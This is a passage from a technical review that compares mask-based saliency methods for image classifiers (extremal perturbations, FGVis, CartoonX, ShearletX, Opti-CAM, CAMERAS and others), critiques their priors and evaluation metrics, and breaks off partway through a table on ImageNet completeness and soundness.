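Fong and colleagues say their innovations "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". Sarpong and Commey make the narrower claim that a hard area constraint avoids sensitivity to the penalty weight. The narrower claim is mostly right, but the designer still chooses the width and shape of the kernel, the resolution of the auxiliary mask, the maximum blur, the temperature T, the list of areas, the required score, the number of rounds and the schedule for λ. The designer also decides whether to search for preservation, deletion or both at once.

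The list of areas can reflect knowledge of the dataset rather than of the network. To test whether their maps pointed at labelled objects, Fong and colleagues used areas from 2.5% to 20% for PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, but from 1.8% to 10% for COCO, because its objects are smaller.

The remaining settings are at least easier to interpret. Anyone can picture 10% of an image or a kernel 20 pixels wide, whereas a λ of 0.0001 means little without the rest of the objective. Two researchers who disagree about the right area can also compare their masks and know that the difference comes from the area setting. This is an improvement, though a smaller one than removing every hyper-parameter.

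Fong and colleagues also guarantee that no mask with an area smaller than a\* reaches the required score. This would make one mask informative about a whole family of image changes. But the guarantee covers only masks in the smooth set. The smallest unbroken run in the table that reaches 3.5 has three pixels, although pixels 1 and 3 alone score 5. The guarantee also doesn't cover areas between those tested. If a\* is 20%, the 10% mask failed, but an 11% mask might have succeeded. In a 224 by 224 image, the difference between 10% and 20% is about 5,000 pixels.

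Finally, the guarantee assumes that the search found the best mask at every smaller area, which gradient descent can't ensure. A comparison by Trędowicz and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They ranked pixels by the maps from several methods, kept the top 10% and filled in the rest by noisy interpolation from nearby pixels. On ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier, the mean probability of the target class was 23.7% for extremal perturbations, 42.8% for iGOS++ and 74.2% for their own method, SEAMS.

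Extremal perturbations should do well on such a test, since the method searches for the best region of a given size. The comparison doesn't test the optimiser alone, because interpolation differs from the blur used in the search, and a nearly binary mask of another size ranks pixels poorly at the 10% mark. Still, the gap is too large to assume that an extremal mask is the best one available.

### Other ways to limit the size

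Requiring an exact area can be too strict. If the mask must cover five pixels, the best mask in the toy example has to include pixel 2, which lowers the score from 6.5 to 5.5. Vasu and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising the sorted mask values only when they exceed the target. On two collections of kitchen videos, the masks marking the regions the model relied on ended up covering about a fifth of the permitted area.

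They argue that the network's evidence now determines the mask's size. This is plausible, but a one-sided limit doesn't distinguish between masks within the budget, so the result may also depend on where the search begins, and theirs begins with nearly empty masks. Their objective also includes a weighted smoothness penalty and a weighted penalty for marking anything in frames that a second, temporal mask has discarded. The latter penalty pushes mask values down directly.

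SEAMS builds the limit into the formula for the mask. It makes the raw values non-negative, rescales them so that their average equals a budget α, and cuts off anything above 1. Increasing one pixel's share reduces the others', and the final average can't exceed α. But the search also learns α, with a penalty of 2α. When the target is a class probability, the squared error can't exceed 1, so a budget above 0.5 can never be worthwhile. Trędowicz and colleagues keep the weight of 2 when they preserve the network's internal representation instead of a probability, although errors in the two may be on different scales. Fong and colleagues objected to this kind of mismatch in scale.

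*SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) imposes an exact limit on the number of non-zero mask values. The images show the retinal blood vessels of premature infants, and the classifier looks for a disease that makes the vessels wider and more twisted. In the main experiments, the limit is half the number of non-black pixels. The method alternates between two kinds of step. One adjusts the mask by gradient descent to improve the prediction and keep TV low. The other copies the mask, keeps the copy's highest values up to the limit and sets the rest to zero. A further term pulls the mask and the copy together over 50 rounds. The size limit does not have to be weighted against the class score, but TV still does.

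Sunger and colleagues chose this design because extremal perturbations broke up the vessels in their images. The smoothness constraint limits how steeply the mask can change, but it doesn't require the marked region to be connected. The kernel also sets a minimum size for the region, since every auxiliary value of 1 produces a full disc, which suits a dog's nose better than a thin, branching vessel. However, SSplain also has a strong prior, because it allows non-zero mask values only on vessels.

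Another complaint about the sweep is that the mask can move to a different part of the image as the area grows, because each area gets a separate search. This happens even with perfect optimisation. In the table, the best run moves from pixel 1 to pixels 3 and 4, and then to pixels 1 to 3. Byra and Skibbe train one small network per photograph to produce the masks for all areas, taking a pixel's coordinates and the requested area and returning the mask value. The masks then change more gradually with area, but this is due to the added network. Byra and Skibbe still use the sorted area loss, and acknowledge that the terms of their objective need balancing.

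### All areas at once

Singh and Namboodiri (2024), in *Saliency as a Schedule*, remove the area term altogether. They object that extremal perturbations still require the designer to tune the region's size to the dataset. Their method learns an order in which to reveal the pixels and evaluates that order by the scores it produces as the pixels are revealed.

The program learns one number per pixel, smooths the numbers with a Gaussian blur and sharpens the result with a soft version of max-pooling, which replaces each value with roughly the largest nearby. It then ranks the pixels by value and finds 20 cut-offs that give masks covering 5%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of the image, recomputing the cut-offs as the ranking changes. The masks have soft edges so that gradients can pass through them. In the preservation version, the objective is the sum of the 20 class scores. A pixel that helps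 the class should rank high, because it then appears in more of the masks.

Keeping the whole image is no longer a trivial solution, because every ordering includes that mask and gains nothing from it. This solves the balancing problem, but the method now gives all 20 areas equal weight. Fifteen of the masks cover more than a quarter of the image, even when the object covers only a twentieth of it. A designer who cares mainly about small sufficient regions would weight the sum differently.

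The masks must also be nested, because all of them come from one order. Singh and Namboodiri present this as a deliberate assumption that a region which matters by itself should still matter when seen with others. Nesting gives a single consistent ranking, but it can exclude the best mask at some areas. In the six-pixel example, this doesn't happen when masks can have any shape, since revealing pixels 1, 3, 6, 4, 2 and 5 in turn gives the best mask of every size. If masks must be unbroken runs, the best order starts at pixel 1 and moves right, so its two-pixel mask scores 2, while the best run of two pixels scores 2.5.

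During the search, the curve of scores tends to become a hump, rising while the masks add relevant regions and falling as they add the rest. This agrees with the porcupine example and is further evidence that the scores are not monotonic over the full range of areas.

In tests on small images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two networks, the method had the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons on insertion, deletion and the difference between them. The tests compared it with Grad-CAM and three other gradient-based methods, but not with extremal perturbations or iGOS++, so they don't show whether dropping the area term works better than fixing it. The tests also resemble the training objective, which for these datasets combined preservation and deletion. But they used hard-edged masks and a different replacement, so the method's results can't be due merely to its own blur.

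### A single closed contour

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) restricts the shape much further. The program learns a centre point and the distance from it to the outline in every direction. That distance is a constant plus a few waves. With the usual five waves, 13 numbers describe the region, compared with 784 for a mask of 28 by 28 cells. This rules out scattered dots and fine patterns. The region is always in one piece, without holes, and a straight line from the centre to any point in it stays inside.

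This removes most of the freedom that produces artifacts, but the method still uses weighted penalties. The objective compares the network's internal representation of the image with its representations when the program keeps only the region and when it blurs the region. It also penalises area and rapid waves in the outline. The area weight changes during the search, depending on the cosine similarity between the preserved region's representation and the original image's. It is 1 at a similarity of 0 and reaches its maximum of 5 at 0.8. Karimzadeh and colleagues describe the trade-off set by this weight as a user preference. They also offer a version with a target area, but they enforce the target with a weighted penalty too.

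Using a contour means assuming that the evidence forms a compact, rounded region. Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a contour can't follow strong concavities, handles elongated objects badly and does worse than pixel masks on fine-grained classes. Several contours can cover several objects, but the user has to choose the number of contours. Because the objective uses the representation and not a class score, the contour doesn't show why the network scored one class above the others.

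The search looks stable, since the contour reached the same object from nine starting positions with only small differences in outline. Changing the penalty on waves altered the outline but not the location. In tests on 100 ImageNet photographs with DINO, a transformer, 81% of the map's weight fell inside the labelled objects, compared with 76% for extremal perturbations. On ResNet-50, extremal perturbations did slightly better, with 81% against 78%. Labelled objects are often compact, so a prior for compact shapes can raise these scores regardless of what the network uses.

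The evidence on faithfulness to the network is weaker. Karimzadeh and colleagues measured it by altering highly marked regions and observing how the prediction changed, with higher values meaning a more faithful map. For DINO, the main results give 0.045 for the contour and −0.052 for extremal perturbations, and the paper presents the positive value as an advantage. But the appendix gives −0.033 for the contour and 0.010 for extremal perturbations in the same experiment, and both confidence intervals include zero. For ResNet-50, the main results and the appendix agree, and extremal perturbations score higher, at 0.091 against 0.050 for the contour.

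## The case against hand-made priors on the mask

A contour described by 13 numbers leaves little room for artifacts, but it also gives the network little influence over the region's shape. Jalwana and colleagues object to this tradeoff in mask searches generally. They accept that altering an image and measuring the output is a faithful way to find which pixels matter to a model, but they think the heuristics and priors that make the search feasible may influence the final map and so make it less faithful to the model.

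Jalwana and colleagues' most concrete example is the "chocolate sauce" photograph in which Fong and Vedaldi's mask covered the spoon. They report that both Fong and Vedaldi's method and extremal perturbations need settings tuned to the individual image to get such results, and that they had to limit extremal perturbations to 8% or 9% of the image. A researcher who didn't already suspect the spoon might not have tried those limits.

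Another complaint is that smooth masks can't show fine detail. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that the usual protections against artifacts depend on hand-tuned settings and make the map coarse or smooth. This matters in medicine, where a diagnosis may depend on a bleeding capillary a few pixels wide. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* adds that when a relevant pattern overlaps an irrelevant one, such as a harp in front of the child playing it, a smooth mask has to keep or hide both.

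Anyone can confirm the complaint about detail by working out the finest pattern that a given mask can contain. The complaint about outside influence is harder to confirm, because it requires showing that a prior made the map misrepresent the model. Jalwana and colleagues base their argument for it mainly on how the methods are built.

### Filtering the gradients

The mildest remedy still searches over pixels. FGVis, by Wagner and colleagues, learns a mask value for each colour channel of each pixel, or 150,528 values for a 224 by 224 pixel image. It uses no TV penalty and no low-resolution mask. Such a search could easily find artifacts, so the method blocks the mechanism by which artifacts raise the class score.

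They treat each neuron in a convolutional network as a detector for some feature at some place, such as an edge or part of an object. An artifact works by activating neurons that the original image left inactive, or by activating others more strongly than the original did. FGVis therefore aims to keep every activation h between zero and its value on the original image:

0 ≤ h(masked image) ≤ h(original), if h(original) ≥ 0

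h(original) ≤ h(masked image) ≤ 0, otherwise

The rule applies after every nonlinearity in the network except the final classification layer. (In most of these networks, the nonlinearity is a step that sets negative values to zero.) Clipping the activations directly would enforce the rule, but it would also change the network that the map is meant to explain. Wagner and colleagues instead run the network normally and change only the gradients that guide the search. The gradient that passes back through a neuron becomes

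gradient × [h(masked image) ≤ max(0, h(original))] × [h(masked image) ≥ min(0, h(original))]

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on the original photograph. If the masked image gives 1.5, the gradient passes unchanged. If it gives 2.3, the gradient becomes zero and the search learns nothing through that neuron. An outline drawn across a clear sky would activate edge detectors that were inactive before, so the search can't profit from those detectors.

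The filter removes the incentive to break the rule but doesn't guarantee that every activation satisfies it. To test the filter, Wagner and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and searched for masks that would make a network predict the class it had originally scored lowest. They started with everything hidden and dropped the area penalty, which made success easier. Without the filter, the search succeeded for every photograph on all four networks. It turned a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, into a pattern that VGG16 classified as a limousine with a probability of 1. With the filter, it succeeded for 0.2% of the photographs on VGG16 and for none on AlexNet, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. This is strong evidence that a pixel-level search can avoid gross artifacts without a smoothness prior, but it doesn't show that the masks for the correct class mark the right pixels.

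The filter is also an assumption about what counts as evidence. In the six-pixel example, suppose the contributions feed a single hidden neuron whose activation is the class score. The unfiltered search keeps pixels 1, 3, 4 and 6 and raises the activation from 3.5 to 6.5. With the filter, the gradient of the score is zero whenever the activation exceeds 3.5, but the area penalty still applies. The search therefore settles near a mask that keeps pixel 1 and about a quarter of pixel 3 and leaves out pixels 4 and 6, although both support the class. The filter has introduced a threshold that is set by the network's response to the original image, not by the designer.

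Removing the smoothness prior revealed facts that a coarse mask would miss. Because FGVis masks each colour separately, its maps showed that VGG16 relied on yellow for school buses but not consistently on the car's colour for minivans. Wagner and colleagues checked this by swapping the colour channels of the photographs. Only 8.3% of the correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. There were only 21 minivans, but the difference is large and the check doesn't use the masks.

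They also tested FGVis on 89 photographs of the retina in which experts had marked signs of diabetic eye disease. The advantage of fine detail was clearest for the smallest lesions, red dots a few pixels wide. When the mask had to overlap the experts' marks by at least 50%, FGVis detected these with a sensitivity of 86%, compared with 50% for an earlier method based on coarse activation maps. The coarse method did better on the three other lesion types, with a sensitivity of 93.3% against 81.6% on hard exudates, for example. FGVis did better on all four types only when the required overlap was reduced to 25%.

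On ResNet50, FGVis had a deletion score of 0.064, against 0.108 for the best of four competing methods (lower is better). This is weaker evidence for FGVis than it appears, because the method searches for pixels that lower the class probability when replaced with grey, and the deletion test measures the same effect. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, removing the total variation (TV) term also slightly improved the deletion score but made the insertion score much worse.

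The filter has no human-tuned settings, as Wagner and colleagues say, but FGVis still needs an area weight. The program tries up to 13 values and stops when the predicted class changes or, for preservation, when the target class ranks first. Grey is also not a neutral replacement for every network. Given a plain grey image, AlexNet spreads its probability almost evenly over the 1,000 classes, but GoogLeNet and ResNet50 clearly favour some classes. *HyenaPixel* (2024), a paper on networks whose convolutions take in the whole image, uses the same filter and adds noise to the input as further regularisation.

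### Masking patterns instead of pixels

A more thorough change is to stop masking pixels. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, start from the framework of Macdonald and colleagues, who looked for a small set of inputs that keeps the output stable while the rest vary at random. The search minimises

average distortion + λ × sum of the mask values

where distortion measures how far the network's output on the altered image lies from its output on the original. The average runs over random replacements for whatever the mask hides. The framework is called rate-distortion because it resembles data compression, in which a program stores as little of an image as it can without changing it too much. Here the program protects the network's output instead of the image's appearance.

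Kolek and colleagues' method, CartoonX, applies the mask to wavelet coefficients. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a coarse version plus details at several scales. In the simplest wavelet system, a row of eight pixels with brightness 5, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9 can be described by two numbers, the average, 7, and the amount, 2, by which the left half falls below it and the right half rises above it. The row 5, 9, 5, 9, 5, 9, 5, 9 has the same average but needs another number for each of its four pairs. A pixel mask would have to keep all eight values to reproduce either row.

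CartoonX therefore applies a small penalty for keeping a large smooth area and a large one for keeping fine detail. The explanation is a picture in which the program has blurred everything the network could do without. Kolek and colleagues warn against reading it as a heatmap, because a smooth grey area may not have mattered to the network. The smoothness shows only that the network didn't need the area's details. Any fine detail that remains mattered enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping it.

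This is a prior, and Kolek and colleagues present it as one. In their account, the choice of representation determines which question the method answers, and for CartoonX the question is which piecewise smooth part of the image leads to the decision. To show why no representation is neutral, they imagine a classifier that takes a point's two coordinates and responds to its direction from the origin. Neither coordinate alone is enough to determine the classifier's output, but if the point is described by its angle and distance instead, the angle is enough. By the same reasoning, a pixel mask with no roughness penalty already favours explanations made of a few separate pixels.

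The example works because the angle suits that classifier. But *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) justifies wavelets on the grounds that they represent cartoon-like images efficiently and that people find such images easier to interpret. These reasons concern images and the people who view them, and do not show that a given network relies on piecewise smooth patterns.

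The choice of wavelet is sometimes visible in the explanation. Most wavelet families gave consistent explanations, but the Haar wavelet, the simplest, produced pictures built from large squares. Replacing hidden coefficients with zero instead of noise made the explanations much less meaningful. But four ways of measuring distortion gave similar explanations, and CartoonX was less sensitive to λ than a pixel mask in the same framework. These comparisons were made by looking at examples.

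In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs, Kolek and colleagues kept each method's highest-ranked components and randomised the others. CartoonX changed the network's output least for a given share of components kept. However, CartoonX ranks wavelet coefficients, which can each cover a much larger area than a pixel, so keeping the same share of coefficients and pixels isn't equivalent. Kolek and colleagues respond that randomly chosen coefficients do no better than randomly chosen pixels. A stricter control would keep the largest coefficients, as a compression program does, without using the network to choose them.

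Viewers can also read too much into the pictures. MobileNetV3-Small classified a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX explanation the dog looks like a baby. Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network may associate the man's pose with babies and babies with diapers. That is possible, but a blurred dog in someone's arms may look like a baby to a person regardless of what the network responded to.

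### Edges that were not in the photograph

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* criticises CartoonX for leaving blurry areas that are hard to interpret and for having no clear advantage over smooth pixel masks. Its replacement, ShearletX, uses shearlets, which are elongated patterns at many angles. They represent edges more efficiently than wavelets, which handle only three orientations. The search maximises

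class probability of the altered image − λ₁ × sum of the mask values − λ₂ × total pixel intensity of the explanation

The last term removes smooth areas that the classifier doesn't need. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the mask has about 3.2 million values, compared with 784 in Fong and Vedaldi's method. Optimising so many values creates an obvious risk of artifacts.

The defence of masking shearlet coefficients is a theorem that it can't create an edge where the image had none. As the scale becomes finer, the coefficients shrink slowly at an edge and faster than any power of the scale elsewhere. A mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, so where there was no edge, the coefficients still shrink faster than any power of the scale.

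The proof assumes an image of unlimited resolution. A digital photograph has a finest scale, so the designers also measured how many edges the explanation invents. Their hallucination score is

number of edge pixels in the explanation but not in the photograph ÷ number of edge pixels in the photograph

If a photograph has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation contains 100 edge pixels that the photograph lacks, the score is 0.05. On 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18 network, smooth masks from Fong and colleagues' method scored almost zero. ShearletX scored moderately higher on average, and pixel masks without a smoothness constraint scored extremely high. One unconstrained mask on a photograph of a barn produced an artificial barn. These results agree fairly well with the theorem.

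But the score counts only new edges, and a mask could outline an object that isn't there by keeping a few of the many lines already in a cluttered photograph. Two of the showcase examples raise this worry. MobileNetV3-Small mistook some hangers for a crab and a football for an iron, and the ShearletX explanations show shapes that resemble a crab and an iron. The explanations may well be right, since the network did return those labels for the full photographs. Wagner and colleagues' test would help check this. If ShearletX could also produce a crab from hangers that the network had classified correctly, the crab would be weak evidence about the original mistake.

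A second score, conciseness-preciseness, divides the share of the class probability that an explanation retains by the share of the image's information it retains. ShearletX scored higher than smooth masks under three definitions of information, for two networks and for smooth masks of 5%, 10% and 20% of the image. However, the ShearletX objective resembles this score, because it rewards class probability and penalises the amount kept. The ratio can also favour a poor explanation. An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9, while one that keeps only half the probability with 5% of the information scores 10.

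ShearletX shows detail that smooth masks can't, but it brings back the weighted sum that Fong and colleagues had tried to eliminate. The main experiments use λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2, though according to the supplement, many other combinations are possible for sparser or fuller explanations. ShearletX is also slower, taking 54 seconds per image in the published comparison against 12 seconds for a smooth mask.

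### Maps built from the network's own features

The next remedy derives the shape of the mask from the network. Each channel of a layer near the end of a convolutional network is a small grid called a feature map. Class activation map (CAM) methods, such as Grad-CAM, compute a weighted sum of these maps and enlarge it to the size of the photograph. In *Opti-CAM*, Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) keep the weighted sum but find the weights by a mask search.

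The program gives each feature map a weight, using a softmax so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. It enlarges the weighted sum of the maps and rescales its values to form a mask. It then multiplies the photograph by this mask and computes the network's pre-softmax class score. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise that score. The objective contains no area or TV term, because the feature maps already limit what the mask can look like.

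For a standard-size photograph, the last convolutional layer of ResNet produces 7 by 7 grids. A map built from that layer therefore has at most 49 independent values, far fewer than the low-resolution masks that critics already find too coarse. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but its features are less specific to the class. The map is still constrained to be smooth, though the constraint now comes from the network's architecture and the designer's choice of layer.

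On ResNet50, Zhang and colleagues found that masking the image with the Opti-CAM map lowered the class probability by 1.5% on average, compared with 12.2% for Grad-CAM and 38.1% for extremal perturbations. The probability rose for 92.8% of the images masked with Opti-CAM. However, Opti-CAM optimises almost exactly what these results measure. It also has no size limit, so it can keep much of the image, whereas an extremal perturbation has to fit a fixed area.

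Opti-CAM, however, scored worse than Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations on both insertion and deletion. Its insertion score was 62.0, against 66.3 for Grad-CAM and 70.7 for extremal perturbations. Zhang and colleagues reply that these tests favour small, compact maps. Since each side's preferred test favours that side's assumption about map size, neither result settles which map describes the network better.

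A more informative experiment used boxes that people had drawn around labelled objects. VGG16's class probability fell by 67.2% on average when Zhang and colleagues kept only the inside of the box, and by 44.0% when they kept only the outside. They conclude that the network uses context as well as the object, so a map that matches the object may not explain the decision well. The straight edges of the boxes may also have disturbed the network, but the result is still a reason not to use object labels as evidence that a map is free of outside influence.

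### Dropping the search

Jalwana and colleagues go furthest and give up the mask search. They begin by criticising Grad-CAM, which enlarges a 7 by 7 grid to a map of 224 by 224 pixels, so by their count interpolation generates 99.9% of the values. Grad-CAM also gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients, which discards differences between positions.

Their method, CAMERAS, runs the network on progressively enlarged copies of the photograph, because a larger input produces a larger grid. It works as follows:

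1. Enlarge the photograph in steps, up to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.
2. Run the network on each copy, and discard the copy if the predicted class changes.
3. Record the last convolutional layer's activations and the gradient of the class score at every position.
4. Enlarge both to the size of the original photograph by bilinear interpolation, and average each over the copies.
5. Multiply the average activations by the average gradients at each position, add up the products over all feature maps, set negative values to zero and rescale the result.

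(The printed formula for the sizes adds ever larger steps and would pass 3,000 pixels by the seventh copy, so even steps are presumably what was meant.)

Jalwana and colleagues acknowledge that the interpolation rule could be an outside influence. They chose bilinear interpolation because it is simple, and conjecture that a simple rule keeps the map grounded in the model. They also report that the maps change when random weights replace the learned ones. But even an enlarged copy of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels gives ResNet a grid of only about 31 by 31 cells, so interpolation still supplies about 98% of the values.

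Enlarging the photograph is also a choice of image changes, in Fong and Vedaldi's sense. A network trained on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels receives objects at more than four times their usual width. Discarding the copies that the network labels differently removes the worst cases, but in the rest it may reach the same label from other features. Averaging over copies favours evidence that persists across sizes, much as Fong and Vedaldi's jitter favours evidence that persists across small shifts.

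The main quantitative evidence is the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map falls inside the labelled object. On PASCAL VOC photographs with ResNet50, CAMERAS scored 94.2% and extremal perturbations 88.9%. With VGG16, extremal perturbations scored higher, at 88.0% against 86.2%. The test scores maps against human labels, even though the case against hand-made priors objects to outside influence on the map.

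Jalwana and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't use labels. They computed small changes to an image that fool ResNet50, and penalised changes outside the region marked by CAMERAS. The total size of the changes fell by 56.5%, and the attack remained equally effective. They took this to mean that the map had found the important pixels. However, the original attack had no such penalty, and many other maps could also reduce the total if used in the same way. Repeating the test with a Grad-CAM map or a randomly placed region would show how much of the gain comes from CAMERAS.

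CAMERAS also marks the spoon in the chocolate sauce photograph, without tuning for that image. This supports its designers' case against hand-made priors by showing that the finding didn't require a smoothness prior, but the case is weakened because methods with such priors had found it first. A smoothed deletion mask and an average of gradients rest on very different assumptions, so their agreement is better evidence about the network than either map alone.

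### Where the assumptions went

Each remedy replaces the smoothness prior with another restriction and leaves the designer with other settings:

| Method | What now restricts the map | What the designer still sets |
|---|---|---|
| FGVis | Activations on the original image | Replacement colour, area weights to try, stopping rule |
| CartoonX | Cost of keeping wavelet coefficients | Wavelet family, number of scales, noise, λ |
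| ShearletX | Cost of keeping shearlet coefficients and pixel intensity | Shearlet system, noise, λ₁ and λ₂ |
| Opti-CAM | Feature maps of one layer | Layer, enlargement and rescaling rules |
| CAMERAS | Activations and gradients of one layer | Layer, interpolation rule, largest size, number of copies |

None of the five methods is free of priors, so the claim that CAMERAS imposes none is too strong. The objection still holds against assumptions that a reader can't see or vary. CartoonX does best here because the question its map answers is stated explicitly. A reader who distrusts wavelets can choose another representation, and the resulting map then answers a different question. Stating an assumption helps readers interpret a map correctly, but it doesn't make the map more faithful to the model.

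Nobody can adjust an assumption taken from the network to make one photograph look better, but such an assumption makes networks harder to compare. If one network has a last layer of 14 by 14 cells and another has 7 by 7, the first will get a sharper map even when both rely on the same pixels. A fixed smoothness constraint would at least be the same for both.

Building a saliency map from the network's own feature maps or gradients doesn't guarantee fidelity either. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, yet most CAM methods could still give importance to that part. One likely reason is that a feature map records where a pattern occurs, whether or not later layers use it there, and a single weight scales the whole map, including the unused positions. CAMERAS should largely avoid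 this error, because the gradient is zero at positions that don't affect the score. Opti-CAM might not, since nothing in its objective discourages marking pixels that have no effect.

An ordinary mask search with an area penalty should handle this network well. Keeping the lower pixels increases the area penalty without raising the class score, so the search hides them, apart from some spillover where a smoothness prior blurs the boundary. Here the hand-made penalty removes an error that comes from the network's features.

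## The case for judging priors by soundness

A penalty that stops a mask from marking pixels the network can't use can be justified regardless of how the map looks. Gupta and colleagues want every prior to have this kind of justification. In their view, designers had justified TV penalties and low-resolution masks mainly by appearance, because these remove patterns that people regard as artifacts. But such a pattern may affect the network's output, so its appearance is a poor reason to forbid it. They propose judging a prior by whether it stops the method from producing convincing masks for labels that the network rejects.

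The argument begins with a photograph of a bird from CIFAR-10. The network gives "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. A mask search for "bird" finds pixels that keep its probability high, at 0.90 on average, as the program restores them to a grey image. The same search for "frog" finds a mask that scores 0.71. Someone who saw only the frog mask, and took its high score as evidence that its pixels were behind the answer, would conclude that the network had classified the photograph as a frog. For a photograph of a ship, the mask for "ship" scores 0.94 and the mask for "cat" scores 0.18, which is still far above the original "cat" probability of at most 0.00001.

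The remedy comes from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove a false one. For a saliency map, the statement is that the network gives an image a certain label, the network's probability for that label is the degree to which the statement is true, and the mask is the proof. The usual tests of saliency maps check only completeness, since they measure whether the mask for the predicted label keeps the score high.

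### Completeness and soundness as scores

Let f be the probability of a label on the original image, and g the masked score, which is the insertion score with grey in place of blur. A method is α-complete for that image and label if g ≥ α × f, and β-sound if g ≤ f ÷ β. The two scores are

completeness = min(max(g, ε₁) ÷ f, 1)

soundness = min(max(f, ε₂) ÷ g, 1)

The small constants ε₁ and ε₂, set to 0.01 and 0.001 in the main experiments, keep negligible probabilities from dominating the result. A label with a probability below 0.01 can't reduce completeness, and a masked score below 0.001 can't reduce soundness. For the frog mask, soundness would be 0.001 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.0014. The final figures are the worst label's score for each image, averaged over the images, so a method has to produce a map for every label.

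Gupta and colleagues illustrate the scores with an ImageNet photograph for which the network assigns a probability of 0.67 to "desk" and 0.13 to "desktop computer". They compare two versions of their own method with the masking network that Phang, Park and Geras built for *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability*. For this example, they set both constants to zero and consider only these two labels.

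| Map | Masked score, "desk" | Masked score, "desktop computer" | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV weight 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| TV weight 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Masking network | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

(The rounded figures give 0.13 ÷ 0.15 = 0.87, so the published 0.89 presumably comes from unrounded ones.)

The weaker TV penalty gives the map with the highest completeness, but its mask for "desktop computer" more than doubles the probability the network originally assigned to that label, so soundness is only 0.44. The stronger penalty lowers completeness by 0.03 and raises soundness to 0.89.

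A mask for the correct label also loses soundness if the masked image scores higher than the original. With the weaker penalty, "desk" scores 0.70 against an original 0.67, which gives a soundness of about 0.95. The six-pixel mask that scored 6.5 on an image that originally scored 3.5 would lose much more soundness. This reduction is sensible because a mask can raise the score by hiding all the evidence against a class.

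But the average can hide errors. The probability usually starts near zero on the grey image and ends at f once every pixel has been restored. For the average g to equal f, the probability must either reach f almost immediately or exceed it at some point. A map can therefore get a perfect result on both scores even if its curve is too low for small regions and too high for larger ones.

### Hiding pixels behind another photograph

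Gupta and colleagues designed a mask search with these scores in mind. It looks for the mask that minimises

average of −log(class probability of the composite image) + λ_TV × TV + λ₁ × sum of the mask values

where the composite shows the original photograph wherever the mask is 1 and a randomly chosen training image wherever it is 0. The program draws 10 such images in each of 2,000 rounds. By default it learns a mask of 56 by 56 values and enlarges it by a factor of 4. It uses no deletion term and no masking network.

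Pasting the kept pixels onto another photograph makes the task harder than leaving them on grey, because the classifier has to favour the requested label despite evidence for something else in the background. The changing backgrounds also make artifacts less useful, as did the varied replacements that Dabkowski and Gal used.

The main test used 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the same ResNet50 classifier for every method. The last column is the masked score for the insertion test.

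| Map | Completeness | Soundness | Insertion with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Without upsampling | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TV weight 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Grey replacement during the search | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Phang, Park and Geras | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × pixel value | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
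| iGOS++ | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

(The caption of one figure gives the default TV weight as 0.001, but the text and the table of results give 0.01.)

Upsampling and the TV penalty both pass the proposed test here. Removing upsampling lowers soundness by 0.26 and weakening the TV penalty lowers it by 0.19, while completeness improves by only 0.02 or 0.03. As Gupta and colleagues point out, no other measure in the experiment strongly supports either prior. Insertion, deletion and the crop-based score of Dabkowski and Gal all get slightly worse when the priors are used.

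This seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, whose insertion score fell sharply when they removed TV. The results probably differ because I-GOS optimises only for deletion, while Gupta and colleagues' search optimises for preserving the score, which is close to what insertion measures. Any limit on that search is therefore likely to lower the insertion score. In both cases, the smoothness prior shows a benefit only on a measure that is not part of the objective.

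Searching with random images as the replacement for hidden pixels gave a completeness and soundness of 0.84 each, compared with 0.64 and 0.76 for grey, even though the test itself fills the hidden pixels with grey. A method usually has an advantage when the test uses its own replacement, so this result is more convincing than most comparisons in the literature. The choice of replacement also had a different effect from the smoothness priors, which improved one score at the expense of the other.

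The comparison with older methods is less reliable because Fong and Vedaldi's results come from a popular reimplementation that differs slightly from the published method, and because both their method and iGOS++ use blur during the search. Still, both methods have TV penalties, and their soundness scores of 0.60 and 0.71 are at best barely better than a random map's, so a smoothness prior does not by itself make a method sound.

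### The price on ImageNet

Gupta and colleagues describe the cost in completeness as small. That is true of Imagenette but not of their own results on the full ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 classifier:

| Limits on the mask | Completeness, grey test | Soundness, grey test | Completeness, random-image test | Soundness, random-image test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
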